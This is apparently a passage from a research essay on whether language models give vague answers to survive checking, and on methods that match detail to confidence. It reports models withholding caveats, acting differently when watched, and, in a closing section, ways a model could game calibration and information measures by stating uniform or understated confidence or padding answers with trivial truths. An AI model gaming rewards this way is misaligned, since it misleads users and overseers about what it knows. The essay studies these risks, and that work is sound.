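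If a model leaves out a year it could have given, that doesn't show that the reward was responsible. The model may have treated "when" as a request for a rough date, as a person might in conversation. The researcher would need to ask the same questions of the model before it was trained with this reward, and preferably of a copy trained with a reward that gives more credit for more precise answers. If only the model rewarded for any true date leaves out years it could give, the reward is the likely cause.

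*Machine Bullshit* tested the shopping chatbot's honesty in a similar way, by comparing its private answers with what it told customers. But the test concerned a yes-or-no feature, which can't be described at different levels of precision. Anthropic researchers have also looked for information a model withholds, using a tool that translates its internal activations into ordinary language and searching for places where the translations differed from what the model wrote. In some conversations, an early version of Mythos 5.1 seemed to treat a caveat as important and then left it out.

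That is the closest anyone has come to showing that a leading model leaves out information it has. But the researchers picked conversations that their monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the result doesn't show how common such omissions are. Leaving out a caveat also tends to make an answer sound bolder rather than vaguer. The same tool might show whether "1958" is active inside a model as it writes "the 1950s", if the tool's translations are reliable enough for single dates.

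### Changing the scoring rule

The simplest version of this experiment states the scoring rule in the prompt. With the chances assumed earlier for Bils's birth, a model should name the decade if any true date earns one point, but the year if more precise answers earn enough extra points. The model's parameters are the same in both conditions, so any consistent difference in precision must come from the rule, not from what the model has learned. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer did this with people, who chose precise answers more often when those answers earned more.

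Models may ignore the stated rule, as they mostly did when Mohamadi and colleagues warned them about penalties for errors. Plain instructions seem to work better. Yona and colleagues found that PaLM 2's answers became much less specific when they instructed it to match its level of detail to its uncertainty.

A model that gives the same answers under every scoring rule stated in the prompt could still be strategically vague. Training might have given it a fixed habit of naming decades, which it would keep even when the stated rule gives more credit for years. Researchers have to change the reward during training and compare the resulting models to detect such a habit.

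Mohamadi and colleagues did this for abstention. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and the penalty for a wrong answer differed from copy to copy. The copy trained with no penalty almost never abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time. The copy with a penalty of 1 abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and was wrong less than 2% of the time. The copy with a penalty of 20 abstained on everything.

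The copy that always abstained may never have learned to solve the puzzles, so its abstentions don't show that it was withholding answers it could have given. Copies with lower penalties solved many of the same puzzles, but the training was also teaching the models to solve them, and a model that answers "I don't know" every time is never rewarded for a solution. The only way to find out whether the copy could solve the puzzles would be to make it answer.

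An experiment on grain size would face the same problem, though less severely. Training on questions about birth dates probably teaches a model few new dates, but it could make some harder to recall. The researchers would therefore need to ask every copy of the model directly for each person's birth year, and compare grain sizes only for people whose birth year all the copies know.

### Telling the model whether anyone will check

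If a model is vague because vague answers survive checking, it should be less vague when it expects no check. To test this, a researcher could tell the model before some questions that an examiner will compare its answer with a reference, tell it before others that nobody will, and say nothing about checking before the rest. Without this last group, the researcher couldn't tell whether the model becomes vaguer when it expects a check or bolder when it expects none. Preference training might well cause the latter.

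The nearest result comes from a collusion game in *Who Else Is In?* (2026), where some models chose vague messages more often when an observer was watching. The messages were proposals to an accomplice, so they don't show how the models would answer a factual question.

Even a clear difference could reflect reasonable caution, since a mention of checking suggests that the answer matters, and people take more care when it does. A model that gives a safe year instead of a doubtful exact date has improved. The change would be strategic only if the model gave the decade while knowing the year, which the researcher can check by asking for the year.

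The model may also not believe what it is told. Anthropic found signs that the early version of Mythos 5.1 was treating a long emotional-support conversation as a graded test, although nothing in the conversation mentioned grading. A model that assumes it is always being graded would give equally vague answers in every condition, and the experiment would miss the effect.

Researchers could avoid relying on the model's trust by scoring some kinds of answer during training and not others. For example, they could reward accuracy on dates of birth and never score companies' founding dates. If the model then became vaguer about births than about companies, while still knowing both equally well, the scoring would be the most likely reason.

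## Methods that match detail to confidence

A model that knows the year Mark Bils was born but is guessing the day has two good ways to answer. It can say just "1958", or it can say "22 March 1958, but I'm only 20% sure of the day". Researchers have developed methods for both kinds of answer. Some edit what a model has written, and others change how the model is trained.

### Coarsening only the doubtful claims

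In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard stated in a demonstration that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Other telescopes had taken such pictures nearly two decades earlier, and Google's parent company lost roughly $100 billion in market value after the mistake drew attention. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) point out that "JWST has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been true and still informative.

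Their method, called selective abstraction, looks for edits of this kind:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into short claims.
2. It states how confident it is in each claim.
3. For each claim below a chosen confidence threshold, it writes a series of coarser versions, ending with an empty one, and states its confidence in each.
4. The method keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold.
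5. The model joins the chosen versions into continuous text.

Suppose a model writes in a biography that Bils was born on 22 March 1958, and its confidence is 20% for the exact date, 80% for the year and 95% for the decade. With a confidence threshold of 75%, the final text gives his birth year as 1958. With a threshold of 90%, it gives only the 1950s, and with 97%, it leaves out his birth. The claim that he is an economist, which has 99% confidence, is unchanged in all three versions.

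Goldsmith and colleagues found this same threshold rule in people. Once the year is likely enough to pass the threshold, the decade's higher chance of being true adds no benefit. A model that states its confidence honestly therefore has no reason to be vaguer than the threshold requires.

To find out how much information the edits remove, Goren and colleagues count how many people each claim could describe:

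*I* = 1 − log(number of people who fit the claim) / log(number of all people)

A claim about a person is scored by how much it narrows down who that person could be, from 0 if it fits everyone to 1 if it fits only one person. The database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. Changing London to England keeps about 70% of the claim's information, while deleting the claim keeps none. Coverage is the share of information a whole text retains, calculated by adding up the scores of its claims and dividing by the total for the original.

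The researchers tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions from LongFact. They measured risk as the share of claims that an automated search of Wikipedia failed to support. Raising the threshold lowers both risk and coverage, so each method produces a curve. The area under that curve summarizes the method's risk across levels of coverage.

Selective abstraction had a smaller area than deleting low-confidence claims in all ten comparisons. The average reduction was 20.7% for biographies and 13.2% for LongFact. The largest was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2's biographies, where the area fell from 11.64 to 7.49. This means GPT-5.2's average risk on biographies was about a third lower with selective abstraction when both methods kept the same amount of information.

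A simpler method has the model rewrite each doubtful claim once, without producing a series of versions. Selective abstraction improved on this by only 7.1% for biographies and 8.3% for LongFact, and for one model it was marginally worse. The comparisons use different ranges of coverage, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but most of the benefit seems to come from rewriting claims instead of deleting them.

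Prompting models to match their level of detail to their uncertainty worked less well than selective abstraction. At the same coverage, risk was 12 percentage points higher for biographies and 10 points higher for LongFact. Putting a numerical threshold in the prompt produced no meaningful trade-off between risk and coverage.

An example in the paper shows a problem that these averages can hide. A model wrote that the Ice Bucket Challenge, a fundraising campaign for the ALS Association, had raised $115 million in eight weeks and "an additional $2.8 million" during the 2010s. With a threshold of 90%, the edited text mentioned only the $2.8 million. A reader would take that as the total, although the original presented it as a small addition. Checking each claim separately can't detect this error, because it comes from what the text leaves out.

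With a threshold of 95%, which should have kept only claims with a stated confidence above that level, the text became very vague. It said that the challenge "required dumping water" and that Beyoncé "joined an online activity". The search still did not support 26% of its claims.

Goren and colleagues deal with such overconfidence by using a sample of fact-checked answers to choose the threshold. For each claim, they find the lowest threshold that selects a correct version. They then set the overall threshold high enough to select a correct version for the desired share of claims. In their tests, the resulting risk was close to the target. The method can therefore work with a model that overstates its confidence, as long as claims with higher stated confidence are still more likely to be correct.

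Human and LLM judges generally preferred the edited answers to the originals, though the strength of the preference depended on the model.

### Asking for a level of accuracy

Selective abstraction edits each answer after the model writes it. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to meet an accuracy level stated in the request, such as 90% of its claims being correct.

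The researchers had a small model, Mistral-7B, write biographies of 500 people, and GPT-4 split these into separate facts. Mistral then judged whether each fact was true, and the probability it gave to "True" served as its confidence. To make a training example, the researchers deleted the least confident facts until the rest met an accuracy target when checked against Wikipedia, and GPT-4 joined what remained into a paragraph. Repeating this for ten targets, from 10% to 100%, gave 3,302 training examples.

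The table shows how often biographies of 183 other people met three of the targets.

| Method | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Target stated in the prompt | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Target stated, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Stating a target accuracy did not help the model without training. Training helped at all three target levels, but most answers still missed their target. The trained model met the 100% target most often, which is odd because an entirely correct biography also meets the 80% target. Someone who wanted 80% accuracy would therefore do better to ask this model for 100%.

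The training examples keep as many facts as the target allows, so they don't train the model to be more cautious than requested. But they train it to omit facts rather than state them less precisely. If Mistral had low confidence in the date 22 March 1958, the procedure would delete Bils's birth from the biography even if the model had high confidence in the year. Gong and colleagues suggest using more varied edits in future work.

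### Paying for honest confidence

The other approach lets a model give its best precise guess and rewards it for stating honestly how likely that guess is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models with this reward:

*R* = *C* − (*q* − *C*)²

*C* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer given with 20% confidence loses only 0.04.

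If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the model gets the highest average reward by stating a confidence of exactly *p*. That reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove both results.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an absurd answer, state zero confidence and lose nothing, while an answer with an 80% chance of being correct, honestly stated with 80% confidence, would lose 0.16 on average. The researchers warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, can teach models to give wrong answers with zero confidence.

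The guarantee in *Beyond Binary Rewards* applies only to scoring rules with limited penalties. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) bases a similar reward on the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident error. If a developer simply added an unlimited logarithmic penalty to the point for a correct answer, an honest guess with a 20% chance of being correct would average −0.30, less than the 0 earned by a deliberate error with zero confidence.

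Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to guess. The table compares the trained model with a version trained only for correct answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

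| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the type of question it was trained on, the model became far better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other question sets, training for correctness alone made calibration worse, while the combined reward roughly halved the original calibration error. But an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

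Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) report in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that, in practice, training on scores such as the Brier score worsens calibration in forecasting. They distinguish forecasting from tasks like the one above, where the model states its confidence in an answer that a checker can mark right or wrong.

Whether the calibration reward discourages vagueness depends on the grader. The next table gives the average reward for Bils's date of birth, using the same chances as before and assuming the model states its confidence honestly.

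| Answer | Any true date counts as correct | Only the exact day counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.04 | **0.04** |
| Year | 0.64 | 0 |
| Decade | **0.90** | 0 |

If only the exact day counts, the model scores best by naming its most likely day and stating 20% confidence. This removes the incentive to bluff, and the asker gets a precise guess and learns how uncertain it is. But if the grader accepts any true date, however vague, the decade is still the best answer. It beats the year by 0.26, compared with 0.15 under a plain correctness reward. Adding a reward for calibration therefore doesn't stop a model from choosing an easier claim to be confident about.

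Damani and colleagues required the trained model's answer to match the reference exactly, so a true but less specific answer received no correctness reward. Their experiment therefore couldn't test whether the reward encourages vagueness. A developer who wants to accept less specific answers would also need to penalize vagueness, for example with an interval score for dates and numbers.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

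Mohamadi and colleagues trained models on logic puzzles using Reinforced Hesitation, a method that lets a model abstain instead of stating how confident it is. The model loses points for wrong answers but not for "I don't know". The prompt also includes an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model isn't confident enough.

This reward favors abstaining over answering wrongly, and the developer has to choose by how much. The copy trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 when scoring did not penalize errors and −2.36 when it deducted 20 points for each error. The copy trained with a penalty of 5 scored between 0.55 and 0.66 across the same range. It gave fewer correct answers but far fewer wrong ones.

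The model may take a long time to learn when to abstain. With a penalty of 10, the share of "I don't know" replies rose to about 90% partway through training, then settled at 40%. A developer who stopped training at the peak would have concluded that the penalty made the model useless.

Abstentions can be useful to a developer who can send the question elsewhere. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each puzzle to the copy trained with a penalty of 10, and passed it to copies trained with lower penalties whenever the reply was "I don't know". This chain solved 88.1% of the puzzles and averaged only 2.2 attempts per puzzle. But if none of the models has learned an obscure fact, such as Bils's birthday, the question will reach the last model, which will guess.

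Another experiment suggests that some of the abstentions were excessive. The researchers repeated each puzzle until the model answered, up to 64 times. For the copy trained with a penalty of 1, correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, while wrong answers stayed below 8%. Its score, counting each error as −1, therefore rose from at most 0.775 to at least 0.845. The model could solve many of the puzzles it had first declined, but the extra attempts also gave it more chances to find a solution, so this doesn't prove that it knew the answers when it first abstained.

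Reinforced Hesitation lets a model abstain without penalty instead of giving a vague answer, but it gives no credit for partial knowledge. A reply that correctly identified only three of the five islanders in a puzzle would be marked wrong. A model trained this way on exact dates would never give just the year Bils was born. If the grader instead accepted any true date, the reward would still favour answering with the decade.

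### The case for precise estimates

People face a similar choice when they give estimates. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, gives the example of someone who thinks there is a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year. Saying "12%" may sound too sure, so the person says "10%" or "pretty unlikely" instead.

Lewis argues that rounding a 12% estimate to "10%", or replacing it with "unlikely", loses information without telling the listener how uncertain the speaker is. The listener can't tell whether "10%" is exact or rounded, and people interpret "unlikely" in very different ways. Lewis recommends giving the 12% and adding how far it would probably move with more work, for example by 6 percentage points after another five hours. He calls this the estimate's resilience.

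Lewis argues that the extra digit is more than noise. He cites research on forecasters, which found that rounding estimates to seven levels made everyone's forecasts less accurate. Rounding to the nearest 10% caused a detectable loss only for the best forecasters. He thinks the others also lost accuracy, but too little for the studies to detect.

If the true chance is 12%, saying 10% adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier penalty, so the calibration reward would hardly discourage a model from rounding its confidence. Rounding matters more when someone uses the figure in another calculation. If the benefit of a famine-prevention programme is proportional to the risk of famine, using 10% instead of 12% makes the benefit look a sixth smaller. Lewis accepts that precision isn't always worth the extra words. Someone going into town can just say "back in quarter of an hour-ish".

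A deeper objection is that the speaker may have no exact figure to report. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines asking a friend about the chance of rain and hearing "0.50496847". Most people would find this silly, and he concludes that some imprecision in belief is reasonable and the only question is how much. *Should you go with your best guess?* raises the possibility that we should sometimes decline to say that either of two outcomes is more likely, or that they are equally likely.

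If Clifton is right, a precise figure with a caveat can misrepresent what the speaker believes. But his example doesn't show that "10%" is better than "12%", because someone who rejects an eight-digit figure can still have a reason to prefer 12% to 10%. His objection is strongest when the speaker has no such reason and picks a figure only because the listener wants one.

Listeners may also remember the figure and forget the caveat. Training on human preferences could make this worse. Reward models tend to penalize expressions of doubt, so the language model might learn to keep the precise figure and drop the caveat.

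For Bils, a precise guess with a single confidence figure, such as "22 March 1958, 20% sure", also doesn't show whether only the day is in doubt or the decade as well. Lewis also suggests adding a range to an estimate, such as a 95% interval of 130–190 for "165 cm". The equivalent for Bils would be "my best guess is 22 March 1958, and I'm 80% sure of the year". This gives both the precise guess and the useful coarse answer, but the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* scores only one answer and one confidence figure.

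### How models could game these methods

A model can be perfectly calibrated without showing the asker which answers to doubt. If it is right 62% of the time and states 62% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero.

The results in *Beyond Binary Rewards* are closer to stating the same confidence every time than the calibration error suggests. On the training questions, the average Brier penalty was 0.37 with a reward for correctness alone and 0.21 with the combined reward. Stating 62% every time would have given about 0.24. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering the model's confidence to a realistic average, and much less from distinguishing good answers from bad ones. The model gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

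The reward gives the model a reason to match its stated confidence to each question. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on each of half the questions and a 30% chance on each of the rest. Stating those figures as its confidence earns 0.45 on average, while stating 60% every time earns 0.36. But a model that can't tell the two kinds of question apart will state 60% for all of them.

Selective abstraction has the opposite weakness. If a developer trained a model to reduce the risk of the edited text, the model could do so by understating its confidence in precise claims. The method would then replace "1958" with "the 1950s", and the result would look like honest caution. Goren and colleagues didn't train their models this way, so their results can't show how serious the problem would be.

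Adding a reward for coverage would discourage understatement, but the model could exploit the measure of information. The measure's count for a fact includes only the people for whom Wikidata records it. If Wikidata listed only 1,000 people as right-handed, for example, "right-handed" would score 0.58, well above the 0.39 for "born in London", although most people are right-handed. A model trained on this score could fill biographies with common facts that Wikidata rarely records. Goren and colleagues compared their measure with web research and human judgments and concluded that it was suitable for their experiments but not as a universal definition of information.

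Even a better estimate of how many people fit a claim wouldn't show whether the asker cares about the claim. For example, an obscure prize may narrow down the possibilities more than the achievement that made someone famous.

Counting facts is easier to exploit. Gong and colleagues define informativeness in their evaluation as the number of facts in an answer, "whether correct or not". Suppose a biography contains ten facts, seven of them correct, and the target is 80% accuracy. Adding five trivial truths, such as "he was a person" and "he had parents", meets the target by making 12 of 15 facts correct. The biography also counts as more informative, although the reader has learned nothing from the additions and the three errors remain.

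Goren and colleagues' measure would score "he was a person" as zero, so a model would gain nothing from the crudest padding. It would still give some credit to any true statement that doesn't apply to everyone. A developer who trained a model on either measure of information would probably also need to reward relevance, as Chen and colleagues did.
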